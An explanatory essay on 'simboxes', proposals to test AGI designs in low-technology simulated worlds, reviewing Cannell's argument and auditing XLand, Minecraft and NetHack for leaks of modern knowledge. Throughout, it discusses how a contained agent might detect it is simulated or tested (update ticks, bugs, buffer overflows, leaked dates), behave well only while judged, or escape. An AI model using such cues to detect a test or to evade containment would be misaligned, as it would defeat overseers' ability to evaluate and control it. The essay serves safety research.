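# Training General Agents in Low-Technology Worlds to Withhold Modern Knowledge

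## The proposal and the reasoning behind it

A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a closed simulated world in which developers would raise and test an AI system before giving it any knowledge of the real one. The term comes from Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. Cannell was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn roughly anything a person can. He proposed using simboxes to test, in a harmless setting, whether a given AGI design would act for the good of others.

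The agents would grow up in something like a historical village or a fantasy kingdom, with magic in place of technology. They would learn its language, master its tools, and compete and cooperate with the other inhabitants to survive. That world would contain no mention of computers. Panels of human judges would watch from outside, search the agents' thoughts with inspection tools, and score how altruistic each one was. In the final exam Cannell sketches, one agent wins enough power to decide everyone's fate. It can then either give up its own life to revive all the others, or keep its power permanently and leave them dead.

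Most of the agents would never leave the simulation. Developers would take out only a score, or nothing at all, unless an agent looked valuable enough to justify the risk of moving it. They would carry over the design instead. In the sequence Peter McCluskey describes in *Blog post review* (2022), each simbox gets a new copy of the AGI, the simboxes grow more sophisticated, and developers then train a final version and release it in the real world. A design that passes does therefore get access to our knowledge, but usually by being retrained from scratch. This matters for safety because the retrained system has none of the ignorance that its predecessors had when they were tested.

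### How agents and language models learn

In machine learning, an agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment supplies the observations and responds to the actions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 437*, describes a recent example, SimWorld, a simulator in which an agent observes a scene and can respond with a command, such as to sit on the nearest chair. The simulator breaks the command down into small movements.

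Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make whatever led to more reward more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right move. In Cannell's design, much of the early reward comes from within the agent, which is rewarded for learning to predict its surroundings and for gaining influence over its own future. He calls the second of these empowerment. One formal version is the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations, which is roughly how much its choices determine what it goes on to see. Cannell deliberately leaves the judges' scores out of the reward, because including them would favour agents that please judges, and a high score would then be little evidence of how an agent treats anyone else.

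Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pretraining. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, such as examples of following instructions. The simbox proposal rules out pretraining on the internet because a model trained that way has absorbed material on computers, AI companies and safety tests before anyone has tested it.

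What would replace all that text? When a critic raised this in the comments, Cannell told him to forget language models for a moment and to picture agents that learn in ever more complex simulated worlds, starting from something like Minecraft. Their training data would be their own lifetimes of experience, which the simulation supplies by procedural generation. That means an algorithm builds the worlds or tasks, so that an agent keeps meeting new ones and cannot simply memorise them. (The two disagreed about what this would cost.)

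### The argument in steps

Cannell does not number his argument, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. What an agent with limited computing power can do depends on the data it learned from.
2. The ability to learn and solve problems in general does not depend on modern facts.
3. An agent that has no concept of a computer cannot suspect that it lives in a simulation.
4. Therefore developers can raise such an agent to general competence and test it safely.

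The best-known part of the case is Cannell's thought experiment about a genius such as Einstein or von Neumann being raised in a village around 400 BCE. With luck, the child would become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but more probably a farmer. The child's brain would be just as capable, but it would pose almost no danger without the knowledge that a technological civilisation has accumulated.

The village supports only premise 1, and it fits that premise less closely than it first appears to. In the main text Cannell says that training data completely constrains what a realistic agent can do, but a footnote lists three factors: the total computation that goes into learning over the agent's lifetime, the quality and quantity of the data, and the architecture. The footnote seems closer to right, and a laboratory sets the amount of computation as well as the data. Cannell expects developers to run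 something like a hundred copies of a mind in parallel worlds, with the copies sharing most of their memory. Unlike any villager, each copy would then learn almost a hundred times faster than its world would lead one to expect.

A worse problem is that the example counts against premise 2. If Einstein becomes a farmer, a judge watching the village learns very little about what he could have done elsewhere. Cannell replies that a simbox is for comparing architectures, so it only has to show which designs have potential, not produce powerful agents. He would build hard puzzles into the world to bring that potential out. This is reasonable up to a point, but it requires a low-technology world where general skill can develop and be observed without becoming harmful.

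Premise 2 rests largely on a view of the brain. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes (2022) contrasts two schools of thought. Evolved modularity holds that people are born with separate specialised algorithms for abilities such as language, physical intuition and social life. The other school, which Cannell calls the universal learning machine, holds that a single powerful learning algorithm acquires all of these within a lifetime. Byrnes sides mostly with Cannell about the cortex and several other large regions, and with the modular school about the hypothalamus and brainstem. Cannell adds that brain regions that normally process vision can learn a form of sonar when visual input is missing. If one algorithm can learn anything, it should not matter much whether it trains on modern tasks such as using spreadsheets or low-technology ones such as herding sheep.

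That inference has a gap, though, because a general learning algorithm doesn't guarantee general skills. An agent able to learn anything will still have learned only what its world contained, and how much of that carries over to other tasks has to be measured. McCluskey is fairly confident that toy worlds can be rich enough to train human-level AGI, and worries more about whether there will be enough computing power to simulate a realistic society around it. Neither he nor Cannell offers an experiment that settles the point.

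Premise 3, as worded, is the weakest. Cannell argues that the agents would lack even preliminary ideas such as computation, and that their senses would be tuned to their own world's physics, so a mind raised in a cartoon would take the cartoon for reality. But he concedes in a footnote that Plato vaguely anticipated the idea of a simulated world and that some Gnostics believed an early version of it. None of them had seen a computer, so agents could evidently suspect that their world is contrived without having computers, though they would need them to do much about it, such as look for a bug in the software. Cannell falls back on a similar point, that Plato was still billions of lifetimes away from being a containment risk.

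"Safely" in the conclusion can mean that the agent does not escape, or that the test result is accurate, which Cannell regards as more important. An AI that knows people are testing it has a reason to behave well until they release it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such an AI stops pretending. Even a vague suspicion could spoil the test, because an agent that merely believes a god is judging it may also be on its best behaviour. Not knowing what a computer is therefore protects much better against escape than against a misleading test result.

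Cannell had been defending versions of this proposal for over a decade. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (Cannell, 2010) proposed a community of AIs that would believe, rationally given their evidence, that they were human. Commenters were unimpressed. One called the idea a naive security measure and asked whether ten-year-olds could pull off a comparable ruse on a brilliant, manipulative adult. Cannell answered that boxing an AI that knows about you is a fundamentally different problem from boxing one that has no idea there is a box. The adult in the comparison already knows that children exist and play tricks. The reply is persuasive for an AI of roughly human ability. It is much less clear that it holds for a superintelligence with a civilisation's worth of computing power, a case Cannell sets aside in 2022 as irrelevant to the first AGI.

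The 2010 worlds were not especially low-tech. Cannell wanted the AIs to help invent things like faster computers, and noted that changing their history of technology too much would make them less useful for that work. By 2022 the worlds were mainly for testing, which made it much easier to give up the computers.

### What the restriction withholds

The aim is to filter out modern knowledge and anything else that would be out of place in the simulated world. Other information must still get in because, as Cannell pointed out to his critic, a simulation could not be built without any. The knowledge to be withheld falls into three kinds, each closely related to a general skill that the proposal is meant to preserve.

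Dangerous technical facts include how to make a nuclear weapon or a pathogen, and how to break into a computer system. It is hard to keep such facts for long from an agent that can experiment and invent. One of the later proposals would start the world at a medieval level of technology and treat the AI's inventing the steam engine as a sign of high intelligence. An agent that does well on that test is rediscovering knowledge its designers left out.

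**The concepts of computing and simulation** include programming, AI, and the idea that someone might be running one's world on a machine. Designers withhold them both to protect the test and to prevent an escape. They would keep logic and mathematics, which any general reasoner needs. This boundary is also hard to draw. Alan Turing described an abstract computer in 1936 to settle a question in logic, before anyone had built an electronic one.

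**Facts about present-day people and institutions** cover who builds AI, how they test it, when they would shut it down, and what sort of message might persuade them not to. The corresponding skill is understanding other minds in general, which Cannell's agents need because they are supposed to learn what others value and then come to care about it. An agent raised among convincing characters would probably learn a fair amount about persuading people, even if it had never heard of any real person. Withholding names and circumstances therefore still lets the agent learn most of the psychology.

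### Later versions of the idea

*A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a later forum post, argues more briefly for the same approach and calls for a massive open-source project to build it. (Alignment here means getting an AI to do what people want.) Cannell imagined many simboxes, but this version has perhaps three, each very large, and its author thinks spending billions would be reasonable. The list of exclusions, stricter than Cannell's in places, covers computers, programming, any mention of AI, our religious texts, and writing about people who create worlds, including science fiction and game design. People could talk to the AI only in text, to prevent leaks from a microphone left on by accident.

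The post also differs in how the AI gets started. Paid writers would work with language models to produce a large body of text set inside the simbox, and would adapt existing material on logic and mathematics. Three other people would check each piece for slips. This text is imported knowledge, meaning knowledge that an agent receives from human recordings, a pretrained language model or its designers rather than gaining it in its world. It would make learning to read much quicker. It could also cause leakage, the accidental entry of withheld knowledge into training, because the language models helping with the writing were trained on internet text. The author lists seven ways the plan could fail, including such a leak and having too little human-written data for the AI to become very intelligent. Unlike most of Cannell's agents, the AI that passes would itself enter the real world and could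 keep learning there.

One forum commenter proposed a related approach without the simulated upbringing, which would train a general AI on a censored dataset with no information about humans or computers, then test it in a sandbox. Its owners could check the art or games it produced for hazardous information and then sell them. This is much easier to attempt because it requires filtering text rather than inventing a world. Both approaches train a system in a restricted world, either a simulated environment or a body of text, from which its makers have deliberately left out modern technology and knowledge of it.

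Nobody has yet carried out any of these plans in full, but researchers can test the premises one at a time using existing agents that learned in generated worlds and games, and language models trained on old or filtered text. The two questions to answer are whether general competence still develops without modern knowledge, and whether the restriction keeps dangerous knowledge out both during training and after deployment.

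## Building the world and checking what it reveals

The builder of a restricted world has to decide what goes into it, then check that nothing else got in. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* describes possible worlds of increasing complexity. The simplest is a text role-playing game run by a language model. Agents type commands, including "say" commands for talking to each other, and the model writes descriptions of what each agent observes. A more complex world would resemble Minecraft, a game in which players dig up and rebuild a landscape of blocks. The most complex would look like the film *The Matrix*, though usually in a fantasy setting.

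The text game is the simplest of these worlds but probably the least safe. Suppose an agent in it grinds saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal together and holds a flame to the powder. The language model has to write what happens next, and because it was trained on internet text, it will probably write that the powder explodes. The agent has then learned some real chemistry. It could not try this in Minecraft, because the game has no saltpetre.

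Cannell's rule for any simulated world is that information generally flows only out of it. He allows some exceptions, and suggests that human avatars might guide the first agents through early training, which he calls "divine intervention". He thinks streaming a simbox to an audience like a television show would carry little risk. Letting the audience join in would carry more, since human players have motives of their own. The rule only covers what crosses the boundary while a world is running, but most of what an agent could learn about us is there from the start, because people built the world.

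### Where knowledge gets in

The more accurate a world's physics is, the more an agent can learn from it about ours. Cannell thinks the exact physics hardly matters, because an intelligent agent learns whatever regularities it finds, and he would copy real physics only where that makes the world richer. This helps with safety, since nobody can use invented chemistry to make a real explosive. But an agent could also learn from the physics that its world is a program. According to the Minecraft Wiki, Minecraft updates 20 times a second and its circuits 10 times, so an agent that timed events carefully would find that nothing happens between updates. Bugs could also reveal the program. One of Cannell's commenters pointed out that players had discovered buffer overflows in *Super Mario World* (memory errors that let them reprogram the running game from inside it), and expected any curious, capable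 agent to do the same eventually. Cannell's answer was to keep early worlds low-tech and not to run them for many generations, so that no scientific revolution takes place. A designer can also fix bugs, though developers of large games rarely find them all.

Objects and crafting rules are easier to check because there is a written list of them. A designer can delete or rename an item, but renaming doesn't hide what it does. If a land mine is renamed a fire rune, an agent still learns that it can bury something that explodes underfoot.

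With language, the obvious step is to leave out words such as "computation" and "simulation", as Cannell would. A list of forbidden words will miss ideas that people can express in permitted ones, and the idea that worries Cannell most is a very old one, that life is a test followed by a reward. He would write belief systems for his worlds in which nobody judges the dead for their altruism, or in which the criteria are beside the point. His example is the Aztec afterlife, which reserved a paradise for people who died by drowning, lightning or certain diseases. (Keeping modern ideas out of a large body of real text is a harder problem, and a later section deals with it.)

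Although the reward is only a number, it can depend on things that nobody inside the world could perceive. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turns the dungeon game NetHack into a training environment. It subtracts 0.001 from the reward whenever an action fails to advance the game's clock, for instance when the agent navigates a menu. This is sensible for training, but menus are part of the software, so nobody in the dungeon could perceive them. A designer could tie the reward to hunger and injury instead, or generate it within the agent, as Cannell mostly does.

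Even when the judges' scores are left out of the reward, they still influence the agent, because developers use them to decide which designs to keep. Picking the best of N designs passes on at most log₂ N bits about what the judges like. Choosing one design out of 1,000 passes on at most about 10 bits, and ten such rounds at most about 100. This is far too little to teach an agent what a computer is, but it could be enough to favour designs that merely look kind. Using a fresh panel of judges for the final test would help somewhat.

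An agent's starting weights are the numbers in its neural network before training in the world begins. Random weights contain no facts. If the weights instead come from a language model trained on internet text, careful work on the world's objects and vocabulary is mostly wasted, because the agent already has modern knowledge. Cannell would also let later agents start with parts of earlier ones, such as the circuits that represent what others want. This is safe only if the earlier agents also grew up in restricted worlds. Since parallel copies of a mind share memory, modern knowledge that leaks into one world could reach all the others. Cannell suggests that agents might experience their copies' memories as dreams.

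Other inhabitants can pass on anything they know, which includes knowledge from outside the world if they are people or language models. Agents trained only in the same world have no outside knowledge to pass on.

### Magic in place of technology

If technology is removed and nothing replaces it, agents have nothing to invent, and the world cannot test whether an agent design could innovate in ours. Magic would supply the hard puzzles that Cannell wants in his worlds, and solving them would help agents survive and thrive, which gives them a reason to try. A magic system could include counterparts of particular technologies, such as a doomsday spell for nuclear weapons and resurrection for mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). Agents could also work through a whole tree of such inventions much faster than people worked through the real technology tree. Magic should not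 make them suspicious, because almost every pre-technological society has believed in it.

NetHack gives some idea of what such a puzzle involves. Küttler and colleagues describe ways to get past Medusa, who lives on an island and turns anyone who meets her gaze to stone. The hero can freeze the water by magic and walk across, or swim. Swimming ruins scrolls unless they are in a greased bag, and a kraken may drown a hero whose armour isn't greased. A towel over the eyes protects against Medusa's gaze, and a mirror reflects it back at her. Working this out takes experiment and planning, but what the player learns would not help anyone attack a real city.

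Magic therefore keeps the incentive to investigate and the temptation that comes with power, both of which Cannell's test needs. The chemistry an agent masters is useless outside that world. However, magic would be a poor proxy if its puzzles were too tidy.

A designed puzzle usually has a solution, but real researchers often don't know whether their problem has one. Cannell also gives no evidence that skill at magic predicts skill at research.

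Cannell would leave out computing entirely. Replying to McCluskey's *Blog post review*, he explained that his worlds would have "dualistic physics", in which minds are not made of matter and the physics does not support computation. McCluskey regards how an AI handles mind uploading as a key test of the approach, and Cannell admitted that an equivalent of uploading may be harder to model without computing. It is also hard to keep computation out of a rich world, as players have built working computers inside Minecraft.

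### Modern content in XLand, Minecraft and NetHack

XLand, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, is the cleanest of the three games. Its landscapes consist of ramps, platforms and simple coloured objects, from which a program generates a vast number of tasks (the next section explains how). It has no books and no recipes for anything real. The agents start with random weights and meet only other agents that learned in the same way. The one flaw is that each agent receives its goal, such as getting one object next to another, as a coded instruction from outside its world. After a while, that world ends and a different one begins. An agent able to think about this would have good reason to believe that someone was setting it tasks.

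Minecraft contains much more. Its explosive, TNT, has the name of a real one, but players make it from sand and gunpowder, and they get gunpowder by killing a monster called a creeper. The game thus gives away that explosives exist and that one can set them off from a distance, but not how to make any. (The edition for schools does include real chemical elements and compounds, so a designer has to check which version the agents are playing.)

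Redstone is a more serious problem. It is a fantasy mineral whose dust carries a signal like a wire. Course notes from the University of Maryland compare it to copper wire but leave out resistance, current and voltage, so an agent that experimented with redstone would learn little about electricity. Yet the notes explain that wire, torches and repeaters, which extend a signal's range, can be combined with ordinary blocks to build a fully programmable computer. University of Maryland's *Logic Gates* adds that nearly any logic circuit that works on paper, including one that adds numbers, also works in the game.

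MITRE's *Digital Logic in Minecraft* (2021), a course from an American non-profit research organisation, shows how this works. A logic gate combines signals that are either on or off. Joining two lines of dust makes an OR gate, because the joined line is on if either input is on. A torch makes a NOT gate, because it goes out when a signal reaches the block that holds it. The game has no ready-made AND gate, but students can build one from an OR and three NOTs, using the rule

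A AND B = NOT (NOT A OR NOT B).

If A and B are both on, both inverted signals are off, so the OR gate outputs off and the last NOT gate turns that into on. If either input is off, its inverted signal is on, so the final output is off. OR and NOT gates are enough to build any logical function.

With OR alone, an extra signal can never switch an output off, so no arrangement of dust could work as a NOT gate. Removing the torch would not be enough to prevent NOT gates, because players can also wire a comparator to invert a signal. The designer would have to check every component, both alone and in combination. Anyone inventing a magic system would have the same problem. Three harmless-looking spells, one to carry a signal, one to merge two signals and one to reverse a signal, could be enough to build a computer.

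An agent playing Minecraft may still not learn about computing. Students on these courses already know what a computer is, and the Maryland notes assume that they have studied discrete mathematics. An agent would have to invent the idea itself, which is much harder than copying a diagram. The game's ending is more explicit. A player who kills the final dragon and leaves through its portal sees a long poem in which two voices discuss the player and compare life and the game to dreams. The credits then list the people who made the game. A designer who knows about this ending can stop the run before the agents reach it.

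NetHack reveals the most about the modern world. Players descend through more than 50 levels to fetch an amulet, and Küttler and colleagues used version 3.6.6 of the game without changing its rules. The official guidebook, Raymond's *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace* (2023), lists among the possible characters a tourist who starts with a credit card and an expensive camera. NetHackWiki's *Tourist* adds a Hawaiian shirt and traces the role to Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels. Küttler and colleagues trained their agents with four characters, including a tourist. The dungeon may also contain kitchen sinks, and the NetHack Wiki, a separate fan site, includes land mines in its list of tools.

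Some of the text is about the game itself. Players come across rumours, and those in NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.0.0/rumors.fal*, a file from a 1989 version, include "Most of the bugs in NetHack are on the floor" and a warning about random generators. The agents' possible actions include commands that display the program's version number, compile-time options and history. The 2000 edition of Raymond's *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace* also lists a command for escaping to a shell, from which a user can run other programs on the computer. Küttler and colleagues' table of commands does not include that one, and they limit their baseline agents to moving, searching, kicking and eating. Limiting the actions is a simple way to keep agents from getting this kind of information through commands.

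NetHack can also give the agent information from outside the game while it is running. NetHackWiki's *Mail daemon* describes a creature that hands the player a scroll when a real email arrives, and reading the scroll typically opens the user's real mail program. The game also takes the hour, the date and the phase of the moon from the computer's clock, and displays messages about full moons and Friday the 13th, according to NetHackWiki's *Time*, which describes an earlier version. Only nine Friday the 13ths between 1995 and 2025 had a full moon by the game's calculation, so an agent that saw both messages and knew our calendar could narrow the date down considerably. A designer could prevent both leaks by compiling the game without mail and setting the clock to a false date.

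How much an agent would learn from these things depends on its starting weights. A network that started with random weights would learn "credit card" only as a string of characters attached to a tool that opens locks. An agent based on a pretrained language model would know what a credit card is, understand the joke about bugs, and probably recognise NetHack. The same game can therefore work fairly well as a restricted world for the first agent and not at all for the second. Küttler and colleagues also suggest that researchers could train agents on the fan wiki and on recordings of over five million human games, which would bring in outside knowledge even if the game itself contained none.

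The table shows what each game would give away to an agent able to understand it.

| Withheld knowledge | XLand | Minecraft | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical facts | None | Explosives exist and work at a distance, but no usable recipe | Land mines exist, but no recipe |
| Computing and simulation | Never mentioned, but goals arrive from outside the world | Materials for a working computer; a closing poem about games and dreams | Rumours about bugs; commands that display the version and compile options |
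| Present-day people and institutions | None | Names of the makers in the credits | Credit cards and tourists; the real date; possibly real email |

Such an audit goes out of date when the game is updated. NetHackWiki lists the current version as 5.0.0, and a designer who switched to it would have to repeat the audit.

### Inhabitants and scenery from pretrained models

A world needs people, especially if the aim is to see how an agent treats them. Cannell distinguishes the agents under test from characters that the simulation itself plays, and thinks designers could use such characters to fake a large population fairly easily. Language models have since made this much more practical. In 2025 AgentSociety, a project at Tsinghua University, used them to simulate more than 10,000 inhabitants, who had about five million interactions. SimWorld, the simulator in Clark's newsletter, had agents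 based on models such as GPT-4o do delivery jobs in a city, where they could cooperate or compete. Both simulate modern life using models that learned from modern text, so neither is a restricted world, but a designer could give the same models parts in a medieval village.

The difficulty starts when an agent questions the villagers. A language model playing a blacksmith will probably avoid mentioning computers, but if the agent asks why people fall ill, the model has to leave out modern facts about bacteria and infer what a blacksmith would have believed. It may reveal modern knowledge without using a forbidden word, for example by advising the agent to boil its drinking water. An agent might also notice that an illiterate blacksmith can solve algebra problems.

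Scripted characters would avoid this, but they would be poor subjects for testing whether an agent can learn what others value. Designers could instead use a model trained only on old text, which has the problems discussed in a later section, or fill the village with agents trained in the same world, which takes far more computing power. They could also have a second language model check every line before the agent sees it. The checker needs knowledge of modern science to recognise it, which is fine as long as it can only block lines, not write them. Even then, an agent could work out which subjects were off limits by tracking which questions went unanswered.

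Generated worlds have the same weakness in their scenery and physics. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a playable world frame by frame in response to a user's actions. The first, from 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games. Genie 3, from 2025, turns a written description into a realistic scene that stays consistent for a few minutes. This is close to the engine Cannell imagined, which would generate everything from cities to blades of grass from text as needed. A model that can also generate a modern street must have learned from pictures of modern streets, and prompting it for a medieval village does not remove what it learned from them.

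Anyone can search NetHack's public source code for the words "credit card", but a generated world is close to impossible to audit in advance because the model creates each street only when the agent reaches it. A person or another model would have to check each frame as it appears. The alternative is to train the generator only on footage with nothing modern in it. For a medieval world, someone would have to stage or animate that footage first, since no film from the period exists.

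## Generated task spaces and the growth of general skill

XLand contains almost nothing modern, and its agents start with random weights, so their abilities must come from their training or their design. That makes it a good place to check whether general skill can develop without modern knowledge. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) trained agents in XLand and then gave them tasks they had never seen. Zero-shot performance is an agent's performance on such a task without further training on it.

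### How a program writes a task

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the behaviour of the other players (the co-players). The world is a walled landscape of tiles, with ramps between levels. It contains movable objects in four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab) and three colours. It holds up to three players, and each sees only its own view and its own goal. A player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three.

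Goals combine simple conditions about which player or object is near, on, seeing or holding which other one. There are about 200 of these conditions, including negative ones. Conditions joined by "and" make up an option, and options joined by "or" make up a goal. If φᵢⱼ stands for condition j of option i, and equals 1 when the condition is true in state s and 0 when it is false, then the reward at each step is

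r(s) = maxᵢ [ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s) ].

The minimum is 1 only if every condition in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied.

Suppose an agent can satisfy its goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or by being near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. The agent is standing empty-handed beside the yellow sphere with the opponent in view. The first option gives min(0, 1) = 0 and the second gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, so the reward is 1. Now the opponent picks up the yellow sphere. The last condition becomes false, the second option falls to min(1, 1, 0) = 0, and the reward stops. The agent could try to take the yellow sphere back, or it could fetch a purple sphere and follow the opponent with it.

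A task lasts 900 steps, about two minutes of play, and the agent learns to keep its goal satisfied for as many steps as possible, with earlier steps counting slightly more. It doesn't observe the reward while playing, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded. The program can generate more than 10¹⁸ different goals made of three options with three conditions each, and a world of nine by nine tiles can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts, so no agent could memorise them all.

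### Picking tasks at the right level

Most randomly chosen tasks teach an agent little because they are far too easy or far too hard. To find useful ones, Stooke and colleagues ran both the agent and a policy of random actions ten times on each proposed task. They kept the task only if the agent rarely scored highly but usually beat the random policy by a set margin, and the random policy did badly. One possible setting would reject any task on which the agent scored above 450 out of 900 in even one of its ten runs.

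As the agent improves, it outgrows some tasks and becomes ready for harder ones. The thresholds changed too. The team trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and occasionally replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one, slightly altering the copy's settings. During training, the tasks became more competitive and the co-players stronger, though the team had programmed neither trend.

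Training ran through five generations of agents. Each generation after the first began by learning to imitate the best agent of the previous one (distillation), and that best agent also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, an agent earned a reward for satisfying its goal, then for undoing what it had done, then for satisfying the goal again. This got agents to handle objects and see what happened. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward.

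In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks, which used about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. At 900 steps every two minutes, that is roughly 850 years of continuous play.

Stooke and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, the agent trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of tasks. Removing either the task selection or the reward for undoing goals made the agent much worse, and when both were removed it learned nothing useful. In a later stage of training, removing the population of agents cut performance by about 20%, and also replacing the specially designed network with a simpler one cut it by about another 30%. Removing task selection cut it by about 65%.

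A large and varied world is therefore not enough for general skill to develop, at least with these methods. The agent also needs a steady supply of challenges that it can only just manage. In a simbox, rivals of similar ability might provide some of these, since they improve as the agent does. The special network contains a small piece of imported knowledge, because its designers built in the fact that a goal can consist of several alternatives, each with its own value. This is harmless, but it means that the agents did not get all of their competence from experience.

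### What the agents could do

The main test set combined 1,678 pairings of a world and a game with seven different co-players. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the tasks, and the team found that the rest were impossible even for a person. Most of the impossible tasks required the agent to make an unwilling opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. A task counted as a success if the agent earned reward on just one of 900 steps, so succeeding on every possible task is a weaker result than it sounds.

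A more informative measure compares the agent's score with that of the best mixture of agents already trained on the same goal. The final agent's median was 112% of that benchmark, and it reached at least 82% on nine-tenths of the test set. After two generations, the corresponding figures had been 79% and 23%. Agents got better across a wide range of tasks, and their weakest results improved the most. But the benchmark consists of other agents, so it doesn't measure how well a person would have done.

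The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. In Hide and Seek, the final agent ran away from the seeker, often up a ramp and round to the far side of a platform. As the seeker, it stayed close to its opponent, so it rarely lost sight of it. In Capture the Flag, with cubes for flags, it usually took the opponent's cube and found its way back to its own base, whereas the previous generation had often got lost. Training had included elements of these games. For example, an agent might have had the goal of seeing another player while that player was trying to do something else.

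In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a raised platform with no ramp, a layout the generator never produced. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge of the platform, froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another task, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both of the others while those two stayed apart. It shuffled them for almost a minute, found an arrangement that worked and left them alone. DeepMind cautions that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it occurs consistently. Still, trying things until something works, and recognising when it has, is useful in almost any world.

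The agents' failures are at least as informative as their successes. When they had to cross a chasm, they fell in and could not get out. Training worlds never contained a place with no escape, so the agents had no reason to learn to be cautious around one. They also failed at tasks that needed more than one improvised ramp. In a third task, the agent had to lead a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player was trying to stay near the agent, but the agent never succeeded because it did not experiment to find out the co-player's goal. This last failure is a bad sign for a simbox, whose agents are supposed to learn what others value.

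Stooke and colleagues studied how agents treated one another in a version of Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. As training went on, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves but were more inclined to dominate much less trained versions. The researchers suggest that cooperation may require a partner capable of it, which is plausible. But an evaluation that included only games between equals would have made these agents look more cooperative than they were.

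The team also fine-tuned the agent on each of several handmade tasks for 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. This raised its score from 39% to 77% of the maximum possible reward. New agents trained from scratch for as many steps scored 9% and earned nothing on most of the tasks. Fine-tuning even taught the agent an easy version of leading the other player to a floor. General training had evidently given it a large head start on new XLand tasks, though that training took 200 billion steps. A later section covers whether it would also help in a different world.

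### Learning a new task in a few attempts

Agents in a restricted world would need to discover things nobody had taught them, and the original XLand didn't test this very well because its physical rules never changed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules that differ from task to task and that the agent often cannot see. When a rule's condition is met, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, those objects vanish and others may appear. The paper's agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory.

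In one test task, AdA has to hold a black cube in a world that has none. Bringing the right pair of objects together creates the cube, but the wrong pair destroys the ingredients. AdA tries combinations in its early attempts. Once it has found the right one, it goes to those objects more directly and finishes sooner. Its weights stay fixed, so everything it learns about the new task is in its memory. Bauer and colleagues liken tasks of this sort to a toy version of experimental chemistry. The comparison seems fair because the agent uses experiments to discover a law of its world, though that law is useless anywhere else.

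Memory was crucial to adaptation. AdA uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which can look back directly at earlier moments, about 1,800 steps in the standard version. A plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into a running summary, failed to adapt. Letting such a network look back at stored moments made up most of the difference.

The researchers selected tasks from a pool of 25 billion, favouring those with high estimated regret, meaning the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. They estimated regret only on the last attempt, since mistakes made while exploring are not a sign of poor play. A simpler filter like the one in the original XLand worked much better than choosing tasks at random, but not as well as selecting by regret.

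Distillation made larger networks worthwhile. A network with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. But when the large network spent its first four billion steps imitating a small, already trained one, it clearly outperformed the small one.

More varied training also helped. Agents did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more. The researchers also found that overly simple worlds can limit how much a larger network improves. Extra computing power therefore can't fully make up for a restricted world with too little in it. The designer has to keep adding complexity and check each addition for leakage.

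Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 human players. After 23 practice tasks, the players attempted 30 handmade tasks that were new to both them and AdA. Each player had between one and eight attempts at a given task. Both the players and AdA improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, such as one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which almost never came up in AdA's training. AdA solved some that people couldn't, probably because these needed very precise control.

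This shows that AdA can adapt to an unfamiliar XLand task about as quickly as a person, but not that it learns as efficiently overall. It had already trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to more than a century of play. That training took about five weeks, including the training of its teacher. The human players had done 23 practice tasks, but they had also spent their lives handling real objects, and most had probably played other games.

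In AdA's set-up, the agent receives the number of attempts remaining and the time until the last one begins, which helps it decide when to explore. A designer reusing the set-up in a simbox would need to change this detail, because an agent under test would also know from it when its behaviour was about to stop having consequences.

### How many levels are enough?

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates. Procgen tests how much variety an agent needs before its skill carries over to levels it has not seen. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) explains that the program varies the graphics, the backgrounds, and the positions of objects within each game's rules. Researchers train an agent on a limited set of levels and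 test it on the full range.

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard test, in which each agent trains on a single game, with 200 levels and 25 million steps in easy mode or 500 levels and 200 million steps in hard mode. In all 16 games, agents trained with standard algorithms such as PPO score significantly worse on unseen levels than on their training levels. So a few hundred versions of one game are not enough for all of the skill to carry over, even though the test is lenient and never requires an agent to play a different game.

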